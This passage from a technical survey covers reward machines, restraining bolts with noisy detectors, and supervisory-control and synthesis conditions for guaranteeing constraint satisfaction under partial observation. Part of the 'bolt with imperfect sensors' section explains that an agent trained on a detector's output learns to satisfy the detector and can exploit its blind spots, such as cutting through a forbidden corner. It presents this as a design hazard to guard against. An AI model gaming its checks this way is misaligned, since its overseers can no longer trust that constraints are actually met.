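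The agent learns its policy and its machine together, starting with a machine learned from random exploration. When the agent observes a label that is impossible according to its current machine, it searches for a better one and, if it finds one, relearns its policy from scratch. On the cookie task and two others with the same layout, this method outperformed several standard deep learning agents, including ones that used recurrent networks as memory.

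The method needs detectors for the labels that take the agent's own observations as input. Those observations are enough in these tasks because the agent can always go and look, for example by walking into the green room to find out whether there is a cookie there. The drink-serving robot has no similar way to find out a guest's age.

### A separate machine for hidden dynamics

In the locked-toilet example, Wu and colleagues used two machines: a reward machine that records whether the agent has visited the toilet, and a transition machine that records whether it has the key. Splitting the memory this way makes each machine easier to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues can't simply look for the smallest machine that gives the right rewards, because that machine may contain no useful memory. With two machines, finding the smallest correct one of each type is enough.

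Wu and colleagues learn both with the same algorithm. They record runs and turn each into two training sequences. The inputs are the same in both, namely the observation and action at each step and the label that updates the memory. The outputs are the next observations in one sequence and the rewards in the other. The algorithm then does the following for each set of sequences:

1. It builds a tree with a separate node for every sequence of labels that occurred, which is a memory that forgets nothing.
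2. It merges two nodes if they never gave different outputs for the same observation and action, and if the same is true of all the further merges that this one forces.
3. It stops when no more merges are possible. The remaining nodes are the machine's states.

The transition machine must keep the nodes "no key yet" and "has the key" separate, because an agent moving from the corridor towards the locked room enters it if it has the key and stays in the corridor if it doesn't. The transition machine can merge "has the key" with "has the key and has visited the toilet", because every movement has the same result at both nodes. The reward machine can't merge them, because sitting on the sofa gives a reward of 0 at one node and 1 at the other.

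The algorithm learns the transition machine first and adds its state to the observations before learning the reward machine. Otherwise, the reward machine would have to account for reward differences caused by where the agent ended up. If the recorded runs visit every state and transition and contain enough evidence to distinguish any two different states, the algorithm produces the smallest correct machine.

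On a 3-by-3 grid, this method took 1.3 seconds, while an earlier method based on integer programming took 5.3 seconds and one based on hidden Markov models took 104. On a 4-by-4 grid, it took 3.9 seconds, while the other two took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds, respectively. On a 5-by-5 grid, it took 56 seconds and the others ran out of time. Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with Toro Icarte and colleagues' local search, saying that the search's running time and quality depend on tuning.

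They also generated a 25-by-25 grid in which a hidden machine controlled which cells the agent could pass through. From 1,000 recorded runs, the algorithm found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Without the step that adds the transition machine's state to the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 states and the computation took 65 times as long. Even with 10,000 runs, the reward machine found without that step had 15 states. A standard Q-learning agent that used its observation and both machine states converged to the optimal policy.

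The algorithm only works in deterministic environments. If a gripper slips on one attempt in ten, the same action in the same situation can give different results, and the algorithm treats each difference as evidence of another hidden state. It also computes labels from observations, so it has the same limit as the cookie agent. But for the lamp or the locked room, where the agent's record determines everything relevant, a few thousand recorded runs could replace the designer's knowledge of what to remember.

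### Estimating the automaton state from uncertain labels

The detectors discussed so far have been reliable. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that knows the reward machine but can't be sure which events have occurred, so it can't be sure of the machine's state either. It receives the correct rewards during training but not afterwards. Its situation is much like that of an agent that trains with a restraining bolt and then has to work without one.

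They prove that the problem is a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment's state and the machine's state. They also prove that access to the true labels can't improve the best possible policy if the agent observes the environment completely, but may improve it if the agent observes only part of the environment. In their example, the environment is in one of two equally likely hidden states, which never changes, and a different action earns a reward in each. Without labels, the agent can only guess and is right half the time, whereas with labels it can tell the states apart after one step and is right from then on. A bolt's signal can therefore be useful even to an agent with unlimited memory.

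Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the machine state:

- The naive method turns each detector output into a yes or no and updates the machine as if the answer were correct.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state. At every step, it weights all possible transitions by the current probabilities and the detector's probabilities.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to estimate the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history.

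Independent belief updating resembles the belief update in the punch example, but it ignores correlations between outcomes. In one task, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that it thinks contains gold with probability 0.3. After one dig, the probability that it has gold is 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, independent updating gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after $k$ digs it gives $1 - 0.7^k$, which approaches 1. The correct probability is still 0.3, because either every dig there yields gold or none does.

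A full belief update avoids the error by tracking the cell and the machine state together. After one dig, "gold cell, robot has gold" has probability 0.3 and "pyrite cell, robot has no gold" has probability 0.7. These probabilities stay the same after a second dig.

Independent updating also can't use new evidence to revise an earlier conclusion. Suppose the drink-serving robot gives a beer to a guest who is as likely to be a minor as an adult. The automaton is then in "broken" with probability 1/2. If the guest later mentions a grandchild, this probability should fall to almost 0. Independent updating keeps it at 1/2 or more because the automaton has no transition out of "broken". Li and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that no detector can make the method correct in every partially observable environment. The naive method has the same problem, while temporal dependency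 modelling can be correct in principle.

They trained agents with each method on the gold task and three others. In one, a car must fetch a package and return home without running a red light, but it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In another, a cleaning robot that can't see the kitchen from outside must leave it with three chores done. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done at the start.

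| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | reverses through the intersection, even on red | enters and does the chores |
| Independent updating | digs repeatedly in the same cell | waits for green | wanders around outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several different cells | waits for green | enters and does the chores |

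The naive car reversed because the light was usually not red, so it always estimated "no violation". The cleaning robot with independent updating stayed outside because it treated each step as a separate 1/3 chance that a chore was done. After ten steps, it put the probability that any given chore was done at $1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.98$. In the fourth task, where a simulated robot had to touch a pillar of the right colour, all three methods led to good policies. The estimates were least certain at the edge of the distance that counted as touching, and the agents could avoid this uncertainty by moving closer.

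Temporal dependency modelling gave the most accurate estimates of the machine state in all four tasks. Agents using it learned about as quickly as agents with the true labels and performed about as well in the end. Agents with only a general-purpose memory made little progress on any task. In the earlier experiments on replacing $q$ with memory, training directly on the constraint's progress also seemed to help.

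This direct training is also the method's main drawback, because it requires labelled data. Li and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 episodes per task, with the correct machine state provided at every step. Such data would be hard to get for many real tasks, but a restraining bolt in a simulator produces it automatically because it already computes $q$ at every step. A designer could use these records to train an estimator of $q$ for use after the bolt is removed, though its accuracy would be limited by how much information about $q$ the agent's history contains.

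### Learning the task from noisy labels

Li and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward machine. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption too, using a method called Prob-IRM for agents in grid worlds. Parać and colleagues (2026) extend Prob-IRM to continuous environments.

When labels are noisy, requiring a machine to fit every recorded run would make it fit the detector's mistakes too. Prob-IRM therefore draws ten possible versions of each run from the detector's probabilities. If the detector gives coffee a probability of 0.9 at some step, coffee appears at that step in about nine of the ten versions. A program that learns logical rules then searches for a simple machine that agrees with most of the versions. Each version the machine gets wrong adds a penalty, which is larger for versions that occur often.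 The agent acts on a belief over the machine's states, computed by independent updating. It learns a new machine when its beliefs at the end of episodes often disagree with the true outcome.

Parac and colleagues tested three noise levels, given as sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. At 0.8, the agent gives an event a probability of 0.8 when its detector fires. This is less noise than it sounds, because with coffee machines in only 2 of 108 cells, a detector must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach a confidence of 0.8. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first event in the task was noisy (or the first two, if they could happen in either order).

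The tasks included visiting places in OfficeWorld and touching moving balls in a certain order in WaterWorld, a continuous environment. The comparison methods were ISA, which learns a machine assuming that labels are correct, and an agent with a recurrent network.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | fails |
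| Coffee and mail, then office | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | fails |
| Four places in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | fails |
| Three balls in order | succeeds at all noise levels | good only without noise | learns much more slowly |
| Four balls in order | succeeds at all noise levels | fails even without noise | fails |

In most of these tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, although it usually took longer to learn. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well with sequences of up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without detection errors falls exponentially with task length.

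They also tried replacing the belief with a simple threshold. At a detector confidence of 0.8, treating every event with a probability above 0.7 as real worked well, but with a threshold of 0.9, the agent ignored every detection and learned nothing. A designer who uses a threshold therefore has to know how reliable the detectors are.

Prob-IRM inherits the flaw in independent updating, as Parac and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent stays at a coffee machine for three steps and gets the same reading each time, its belief that it has coffee goes from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They report that this made little practical difference, but a similar build-up mattered when they made all the detectors noisy. With the correct, handwritten reward machine, each step added a little to the belief that the agent had already got the coffee and reached the office, which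 could end the episode too early. The learned reward machine was less sensitive to the build-up, and agents using it did better than those using the handwritten one.

The build-up could also distort what an agent learns, because Prob-IRM computes training rewards from the same beliefs. Apart from bonuses for progress, the reward for a step is the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. The agent therefore earns reward for becoming more confident that the task is complete, even without justification.

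### A bolt with imperfect sensors

This problem is worse for a restraining bolt with unreliable sensors, because the agent depends on the bolt for both $q$ and the reward. Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) built such a bolt in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*. It receives images and uses a separate classifier for each fluent to estimate the probability that the fluent is true. In their motivating example, a hospital guard tells a patrol robot not to stop staff with a high security clearance, and the guard has to recognise those staff on camera.

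The bolt treats a fluent as true if its classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5, and it updates the automaton accordingly. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the automaton still advances, but the agent receives a small penalty. The penalty is meant to make the agent satisfy the constraint in a way that the bolt can detect with high confidence. Giving the automaton separate transitions for high and low confidence could have the same effect, but a transition that depends on $n$ fluents would then become $2^n$ transitions.

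Verma and colleagues tested the bolt on a 6-by-6 grid where the agent had to reach a green square. Its reward was -1.5 per step and 100 at the goal. The four constraints were to stay on the edge of the grid, to avoid the top-right corner, to visit the top-right corner only once, and to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner only once, but not both. The agents followed all four.

The last constraint is the most informative. The reward was the same for either corner, but the classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, so a visit there always incurred the penalty. The agent avoided that corner and made its detour through the top-right one, whose classifier worked perfectly.

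Verma and colleagues also tried Breakout, with the constraint of eventually clearing the left-hand column of bricks. After 2.8 million frames of training, the agent had an average reward of −240 and did not follow the constraint. Noise in the bolt probably had little to do with this failure, since they describe the agent as unable to solve the game at all. They tried only one learning algorithm on Breakout and planned to test others.

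The evidence from the grid is also limited. Verma and colleagues checked compliance by inspecting the agents' behaviour, which is feasible on 36 cells but gives no failure rate. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. For the last constraint, the agent is reported to average 78 steps to the goal and a reward of 78.42, but at 1.5 per step, 78 steps alone would incur a penalty of 117. For the first, one agent is reported to average 90 steps and a reward of 79.48, although 90 steps would incur a penalty of 135.

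The agent preferred the top-right corner because the classifier's confidence was high there. This looks like good behaviour because the classifier was also accurate in that corner. If the classifier had mistakenly given 0.95 in some other cell, the agent would have preferred that cell just as much, because an agent that learns from a detector's output learns to satisfy the detector.

The incentive is worse for prohibitions. Verma and colleagues' bolt penalizes being unsure that a fluent is true, but not being unsure that it is false. Suppose the agent must avoid a corner, and the classifier outputs only 0.4 when the agent is in it. The bolt treats the agent as elsewhere, so the agent can cut through the corner whenever that is shorter.

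How far the true constraint and the detected one can diverge depends on how often the detectors are wrong. If the bolt's automaton accepts a run and every reading was correct, the run really satisfies the constraint. Therefore

$$P(\text{constraint satisfied}) \geq P(\text{bolt's automaton accepts}) - P(\text{at least one reading is wrong})$$

If each reading is wrong with probability 0.001, the last term is at most 0.1 over 100 steps. But 0.001 must be the error rate under the policy the agent ends up with. A classifier can be right on 99.9% of test images and wrong every time in one corner, and training will lead the agent to that corner if it can get more reward there.

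It therefore matters whether detector errors affect the reward or only the agent's input. Li and colleagues trained their agents with correct rewards, so a policy that exploited a detector's mistakes earned less reward, and the pillar-touching agents learned to move to where their detectors worked. If the reward comes from the faulty detector, training reinforces the mistake. A designer with a simulator can avoid this by computing rewards from the simulator's own variables and using the imperfect detectors only to produce the $q$ that the agent receives. The agent then has a reason to learn when $q$ is unreliable, and the designer can measure how often the agent actually breaks the constraint.

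## Conditions for a guarantee under partial observation

Counting violations in a simulator estimates how often an agent breaks its constraint, but it can't guarantee that the agent never will. A guarantee requires a model of how the agent's actions and observations relate to the fluents. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents without one, though they accept that formal verification would need it. For designers who have such a model, two older fields, supervisory control and program synthesis, offer exact conditions under which an agent with limited sensors can satisfy a constraint on every run.

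### Controllability and observability

Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as "a part arrives" or "the machine breaks down". A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them when it chooses. It can't disable uncontrollable events such as breakdowns, and it can't force any event to happen. It may also be unable to see some events or to tell others apart.

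This theory applies to a learning agent treated as its own supervisor. The agent's actions are the controllable events, all other events are uncontrollable, and its sensors determine what it can observe.

Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, including unfinished ones, and let $K$ be the subset that the designer permits. $K$ must be prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted. Let $P(x)$ be what the supervisor observes of a sequence $x$.

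- $K$ is controllable if, for every $x$ in $K$ and every uncontrollable event $u$, whenever $xu$ is in $L$ it is also in $K$.
- $K$ is observable if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $K$ with $P(x) = P(y)$ and every event $e$, whenever $xe$ is in $K$ and $ye$ is in $L$, $ye$ is also in $K$.

Controllability means that no event outside the supervisor's control can lead from permitted behaviour to forbidden behaviour. Observability means that no two histories that look alike to the supervisor require different decisions.

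In *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988), Lin and Wonham determined when a supervisor exists under both kinds of limit. As Ramadge and Wonham state the result, for a nonempty, prefix-closed $K$, a supervisor that sees only $P(x)$ can make the system's behaviour exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. After each observation, the supervisor enables an event if the event is allowed after at least one permitted history that matches the observation. Observability ensures that the event is acceptable after all the other matching histories.

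The drink-serving robot is a small test case. An adult or a minor arrives as a guest, and the robot serves beer or coke. The robot sees only that someone has arrived. One designer permits everything except beer for a minor, and another permits only coke.

| Event | Everything except beer for a minor | Only coke |
|---|---|---|
| beer after "adult arrives" | permitted | forbidden |
| beer after "minor arrives" | forbidden | forbidden |
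| coke after "adult arrives" | permitted | permitted |
| coke after "minor arrives" | permitted | permitted |
| Controllable? | yes | yes |
| Observable? | no | yes |

Both specifications are controllable because they permit either kind of guest to arrive. The first isn't observable, since the two arrivals look alike but require different decisions about beer. (A specification that permitted only adults to arrive would fail the test for controllability, because the robot can't stop a minor from coming in.)

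The first specification fails, even though the robot can easily avoid giving alcohol to minors, because the theorem gives conditions for producing exactly the behaviour in $K$, including serving beer to adults. To guarantee that the robot's behaviour stays within $K$, it is enough to find a smaller specification inside $K$ that is controllable and observable, such as "only coke".

But a smaller specification may be useless. If adults must get beer and minors must get coke, the only nonempty specification that passes both tests is the one where a guest arrives and the robot serves nothing. To exclude such solutions, Ramadge and Wonham mark some sequences as completed tasks and require that the system can always go on to complete one. For a supervisor that sees every event, they prove that a set $K$ of completed sequences is achievable in this way if and only if it is controllable and

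$$\overline{K} \cap L_m = K$$

where $\overline{K}$ contains all beginnings of sequences in $K$ and $L_m$ contains all completed sequences. The second condition excludes specifications that forbid some completed sequence while permitting a longer one that begins with it.

### Choosing among partial solutions

When the supervisor sees everything, the largest controllable part of $K$ always exists, and an algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the number of states. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through five rooms by separate one-way doors, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals apart and make sure they can always return to their starting rooms. The animals' positions have 25 combinations, but the least restrictive supervisor needs only two states of memory. If one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor confines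 the other to its own starting room.

Under partial observation, there may be no single best solution. Suppose the robot guards a bowl of punch. It can keep guests away from the bowl, but if it lets them near, it won't notice whether someone adds rum. It can also serve a child a glass, which ends the evening, but it must not do so after someone has added rum. The robot can keep the guests away and serve the child, or let the guests near and not serve the child. Both solutions are safe, but each permits something the other forbids, and a robot that permitted everything in both would sometimes give the child rum.

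Ramadge and Wonham suggest looking for a normal specification, which satisfies

$$K = L \cap P^{-1}(P(K))$$

With a normal specification, what the supervisor sees is always enough to determine whether the behaviour so far is permitted. Every prefix-closed normal specification is observable, and a unique largest controllable and normal part of $K$ always exists. In the punch example, though, this part is the solution that lets guests near the bowl and never serves the child, not the one most hosts would want. An evening with added rum looks the same to the robot as one without, so a normal specification that permits one has to permit the other.

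The restriction is milder in their example with two vehicles. The vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section at once. The supervisor controls stoplights but can't detect one of the crossings between sections. A description of all collision-free behaviour has 30 states and 40 transitions, and the largest controllable and normal part has 26 states and 32 transitions. The second vehicle has to wait at the station until the first reaches the last section, and one of the stoplights goes unused.

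Checking a given specification takes comparatively little computation. Schmidt's lecture notes describe a verifier automaton that follows two permitted histories that look alike and searches for an event permitted after only one of them. If the specification has $|Y|$ states and the system has $|X|$, the check takes time proportional to $|Y|^2|X|$.

A designer might instead expand $K$ until it becomes observable. Masopust's *Complexity of Infimal Observable Superlanguages* studies the smallest prefix-closed and observable specification that contains $K$. If $K$ needs $n$ states, this specification needs at most $2^n + 1$, and in some cases at least $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 2^n - 1$. In the robot example, the expansion is unwelcome because a specification that allows beer for adults must also allow it for minors.

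### Synthesis from a formula

In supervisory control, the designer starts with a set of permitted sequences. If the designer starts with a temporal-logic formula instead, an algorithm can construct the controller directly from it. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability*, divide the formula's true-or-false variables into those the agent sets and those the environment sets, and let the agent see only some of the environment's variables. The problem is to find a strategy that relies only on what the agent has seen and makes the formula true whatever values the environment sets.

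The environment can behave in any way in this set-up, so the designer has to put what they know about it into the formula. A typical formula has the form "if the environment follows these rules, the agent achieves this goal". If the environment breaks the rules, the formula is true whatever the agent does.

Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, use a guessing game as a test. A hidden target stands on one of $n$ positions in a row, and at every step it must move to a neighbouring position. The agent guesses a position at each step and learns only whether it was right. It can always win by keeping track of where the target could be. For four positions, the guesses are 2, 3, 3, 2:

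| Possible positions | Guess | Possible positions after a miss | Possible positions after the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | none | |

De Giacomo and Vardi's first method does the same with the states of the constraint automaton. It doesn't estimate probabilities, as the belief updates in the previous section did, but only records which states are possible:

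1. Start with the set that contains only the automaton's start state.
2. After each step, replace the current set $B$ with $B' = \{\delta(q, \ell') : q \in B\}$, where $\ell'$ ranges over all combinations of variables compatible with what the agent did and saw.
3. Count a set as won if every state in it is accepting, because the agent can then stop in the knowledge that the formula is true.
4. Also count a set as won if the agent has some choice that leads to a won set whatever it sees next. Repeat this until no more sets qualify.

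A strategy exists if and only if the starting set is won. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that this method finds a strategy whenever one exists. For the lamp that switches at every step, the set always has one member, so the method finds "wait, then press" immediately.

The agents don't receive the automaton state $q$. If a bolt sent it, the agent could learn far more than the designer intended. In the guessing game, the automaton must store the target's last position to check that the target follows the rules, so an agent that received $q$ would know where the target had just been.

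A strategy can also succeed without narrowing down the possibilities. In another of Tabajara and Vardi's games, coins lie in a circle. The agent flips one coin per turn and learns how it landed, while an opponent may secretly swap the two coins next to it. The agent wins once every coin shows heads. With an even number of coins, at least four, the agent can turn all the even-numbered coins to heads first and then all the odd-numbered ones. Each flip lets the opponent swap only coins from the other group, so the finished coins stay heads. With three coins, there is no winning strategy, because every flip lets the opponent swap the other two.

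### What the search costs

The number of sets can be exponential in the number of automaton states. The 17-state automaton for two party guests has up to 131,071 nonempty sets. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that, if the designer starts from an automaton, the problem is among the hardest solvable in exponential time (EXPTIME-complete). If the agent could see everything, solving it would take time linear in the number of states.

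If the designer starts from a formula, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, so tracking sets could take triply exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi avoid one of these exponentials by building a nondeterministic automaton for the runs that violate the formula, erasing the hidden variables from it, and then converting it into a deterministic automaton for the runs that are certain to satisfy the formula. This takes doubly exponential time, and no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The bound is the same with full observation, so hiding variables does not increase the worst-case complexity.

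Tabajara and Vardi proved a related hardness result that helps explain the source of the difficulty. In their proof, the agent has to write out a long computation, including a counter with many digits, and the environment secretly chooses one digit to check. Because the agent doesn't know which digit it is, it can only be sure of winning by getting them all right. A short specification with a few hidden variables can therefore force the agent to carry out an enormous computation.

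Tabajara and Vardi built the first working tools for the problem and found that the set-tracking method was often faster in practice than the method with the better worst-case bound. A third method, which leaves the hidden variables to an existing logic tool, ran out of memory more often but tended to be faster when it didn't.

Alon and colleagues later found that tracking sets doesn't require the third exponential. They represent each set by a single formula, the conjunction of everything that might remain to be satisfied, and treat sets with equivalent formulas as one. A formula with $n$ subformulas then gives at most about $2^{2^n}$ sets. In their example, the controller sets $o$, sees $i$ and doesn't see $u$. If $u$ is true at the last step, $o$ must at some point equal $i$, and otherwise at least one of $i$ and $o$ must at some point be true. Since the controller can't see $u$, it has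 to satisfy the conjunction of both conditions. If $i$ is true, setting $o$ to true satisfies both. If $i$ is false, the controller first sets $o$ to false to match, and then to true.

Their tool also stops building sets as soon as it finds a winning strategy. The tool was on average 28 to 127 times as fast as the better of the older tools on Tabajara and Vardi's three families of games. It was 5 to 7,900 times as fast on four families from a synthesis competition, with half of the inputs hidden at random. Stopping early made the tool only 1.2 to 17 times as fast, so most of the gain came from the new way of building sets. Alon and colleagues expect the technique to extend to formulas with quantifiers, which Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi used in 2025 for synthesis with unreliable inputs.

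### Guarantees when chance is involved

Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, which is too strict if a gripper slips only occasionally. A POMDP adds probabilities to the model. With the constraint included, its state is again the triple $(q, s, \ell)$. The agent sees only $q$ and $s$, or only $s$ if there is no bolt. We can add an action "stop" that leads to success if $q$ is accepting and to failure otherwise. Satisfying the constraint then means reaching success.

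For sure satisfaction, the designer can use the sets from the previous method. Almost-sure satisfaction is decidable too, in exponential time, and again depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are:

1. List all sets of triples that could be the set of current possibilities.
2. At each listed set, allow an action only if every set it can lead to is still on the list.
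3. Remove a set if it contains a triple from which allowed actions could never reach success.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the list stops changing.

If the starting set is still on the list, the agent can choose at random among the allowed actions. It then always has some minimum chance of succeeding within a fixed number of steps, so it eventually succeeds with probability one.

This means that the robot with the punch machine and the smell sensor has no policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely. The sensor was right 80% of the time, so either reading was possible with either kind of punch. The robot can become as confident as it likes that the punch is alcohol-free, but it can never rule out alcohol. The same would be true with a sensor that was right 99.99% of the time. If the robot instead had a light that never comes on when the punch contains alcohol, and comes on half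 the time when it doesn't, it could press the button and check the light until it came on, and then serve. This policy succeeds almost surely. For a guarantee, a detector that never indicates that alcoholic punch is safe is better than one that is nearly always right, even if it often fails to identify alcohol-free punch.

Probability thresholds are much harder. With a fixed limit on the number of steps, there are finitely many histories, so a program can in principle compare all the policies. Without a limit, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability. One can show this using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle made of pairs of words. The aim is to choose a sequence of pairs so that the first words, joined together, spell the same text as the second words. With the pairs (1, 12) and (21, 1), taking them in order gives 121 both ways.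 Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can always tell whether such a puzzle has a solution.

An agent that observes nothing chooses pairs of words one at a time and stops after choosing at least one pair. A hidden process depends on the first word of each pair and starts as "undecided". When the agent chooses a pair whose first word is $u$, an undecided process becomes "yes" with probability $0.u$ (the word read as a fraction in base 3), stays undecided with probability $3^{-|u|}$, where $|u|$ is the length of the word, and otherwise becomes "no". The probability that the process ends as "yes" is exactly $U$, the base 3 fraction formed by joining the chosen first words. For example, if the joined text is 121, $U$ is 16/27. A second process follows the same rule for the second words, and its probability of ending as "yes" is the corresponding fraction $V$.

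A hidden coin now selects one of the two processes. If it selects the first, the round is good if that process ended in "yes". If it selects the second, the round is good if that process did not. The probability of a good round is

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{U - V}{2}$$

Suppose the world runs two such rounds independently on the same choices, and the agent succeeds if the first round is good and the second isn't. The probability of success is $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if $U = V$, meaning the two texts are the same. An algorithm that could tell whether the agent can succeed with probability at least 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem.

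There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty, as the robot with the smell sensor can. The same is true of deciding whether an agent can almost surely bring about a state of affairs that then lasts forever.

### What a learner would have to know

A learner in the 2019 set-up has no model. How much of a model it must be given depends on the standard the designer wants to guarantee.

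| Standard | Knowledge needed | General algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| sure | which transitions are possible | yes |
| almost sure | which transitions are possible | yes |
| at least a given probability, limited number of steps | transition probabilities | yes |
| at least a given probability, no limit | transition probabilities | no |

To guarantee that an agent always satisfies a constraint, a designer needs a list of possible transitions that includes every one that can happen. Including transitions that never happen makes the agent more cautious than necessary, but any guarantee still holds. If the list omits a transition that does happen, the guarantee may not hold. Experience alone can't show that the list is complete, because a transition that hasn't happened yet may be impossible or just rare. After 10,000 independent runs without a violation, a designer can be 95% confident that the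 policy breaks the constraint in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. That bound may be good enough, but it holds only while conditions stay the same as in those runs.

The observability condition applies to a learner whether or not anyone has checked it. A policy can depend only on what the agent has received, so the agent makes the same decision after histories that look the same to it. If the constraint requires different decisions after those histories, training can only find a compromise. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the constraint and the sensors, and a designer with a model could check it before training begins.

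*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) applies supervisory control to constraints on the agent's own sequence of actions, such as a rule that a robot with a faulty motor must never turn right twice in a row. The supervisor monitors the actions and blocks any that would break the rule, so it needs no model of the environment.

Chen needs a model to show that the agent can still learn the best unconstrained policy. The agent can do this only if it can still try every action in every state. On a 4-by-4 grid, a ban on two consecutive moves to the right leaves every state and action available, because the agent can reach each cell in several ways. But if the agent may move right only after two consecutive moves up, it can never move right in the two lower rows. Chen's general test for whether every action remains available in every state assumes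 a known, deterministic environment.

A guarantee is also possible if the bolt can block actions, as in Varricchione and colleagues' work on action masking. Because the bolt detects the guests' ages, it can let the robot serve beer to adults and block it from serving minors, even when the two cases look the same to the robot. Only controllability then matters. The designer still has to know that serving beer is the action that would break the rule, but doesn't need to know what the robot's sensors detect.

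More recent guarantees also depend on knowledge that the 2019 learner lacks. Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 method, which minimises norm violations, uses the transition probabilities and requires the agent's own state and action to determine the labels. Alon and colleagues' 2026 controllers can handle hidden variables that the agent's record doesn't determine. But they don't learn, and the formula must contain every fact about the environment that the controller relies on.

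If a model is available, it may be easier to let the agent learn first and verify its policy afterwards. The fluents are hidden only from the agent, so the verifier can see the complete triple $(q, s, \ell)$ in the model. With a fixed policy on $(q, s)$, the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Checking whether the chain can reach a violation takes time proportional to its size, and solving a system of linear equations gives the exact probability of success. None of this requires tracking sets, and the threshold question becomes easy because it concerns one policy instead of all of them.

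The 2019 agents would have been good candidates for a model-based proof, at least in the smaller tasks, because they stored their situation as two integers and the simulators already computed the fluents. For Cocktail Party, the model would need the map, the fixed seats, each guest's age and the effect of every action. The proof would no longer apply if two guests swapped seats.

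## Constraints that cannot be satisfied, and constraints satisfied by accident

If a robot satisfies its constraint on seven evenings out of ten, the designer can't tell from the score alone whether more training would help. Even if the robot satisfies it on all ten, it may depend on some regularity in the training evenings that won't last.

### Four causes of failure

Even a well-trained agent can fall short of its constraint, for any of four reasons:

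- No action changes the fluent, as with rain.
- The agent can change the fluent but can't tell when it should, like a robot that doesn't know which guest is a minor.
- The signal that would help arrives only after an irreversible violation, when the automaton has already moved to "broken".
- The policy has too little memory, like the lamp agent's policy on $(q, s)$, which couldn't count steps.

A designer with a simulator can separate these causes by training three agents on the same constraint. The first reads only $q$ and $s$, the second also has a memory, and the third also reads the fluents. If the second agent succeeds and the first fails, the first lacked memory. If only the third succeeds, the others lacked information, and the designer can check the recorded values of $q$ to see whether that information arrived and how late. If all three fail, the agent probably has no control over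 the fluent, although a poor learning algorithm would give the same result.

The knowledge of preconditions principle, named in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016), explains why an agent that lacks information can't be certain of success. It says that if a fact must hold whenever an agent takes a certain action, the agent must know that fact when it acts. For example, a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit must know that the customer's credit is good. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. If the agent acted without knowing the fact, there would be another possible situation in which it had the same information but the fact was false. It would act there too, and so break the rule.

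If the only rule is "no alcohol to minors", the robot can satisfy it without knowing anyone's age by never serving beer. But if adults must get beer and only minors may get juice, whether each option is allowed depends on the customer's age, which the robot doesn't know.

### The best possible success rate

How often such a robot can succeed depends on the odds of the hidden situations. Suppose there are two of them, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the agent has to make an irreversible choice. Two assumptions describe its difficulty:

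1. The situations look identical until the choice. Every record the agent might have by then is equally likely in both.
2. No course of action works in both. Whatever the agent chooses, it gives up the chance of satisfying the constraint in at least one of the situations.

Then no policy satisfies the constraint with a probability above $\max(p, 1-p)$.

To prove this, let $\pi(c)$ be the probability that the policy chooses option $c$. By the first assumption, $\pi(c)$ is the same in both situations. Let $f_1(c)$ and $f_2(c)$ be the highest probabilities of satisfying the constraint after choice $c$ in each situation. The overall probability of success is at most

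$$\sum_c \pi(c)\,\big[\,p\,f_1(c) + (1-p)\,f_2(c)\,\big]$$

By the second assumption, for every $c$, $f_1(c)$ or $f_2(c)$ is zero, so each bracket is at most the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The sum is an average of the brackets, so it can't exceed this bound either. The agent reaches the bound if some option always works in the more likely situation.

The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, the reward or the size of the agent's memory, so improving any of these can't raise the limit.

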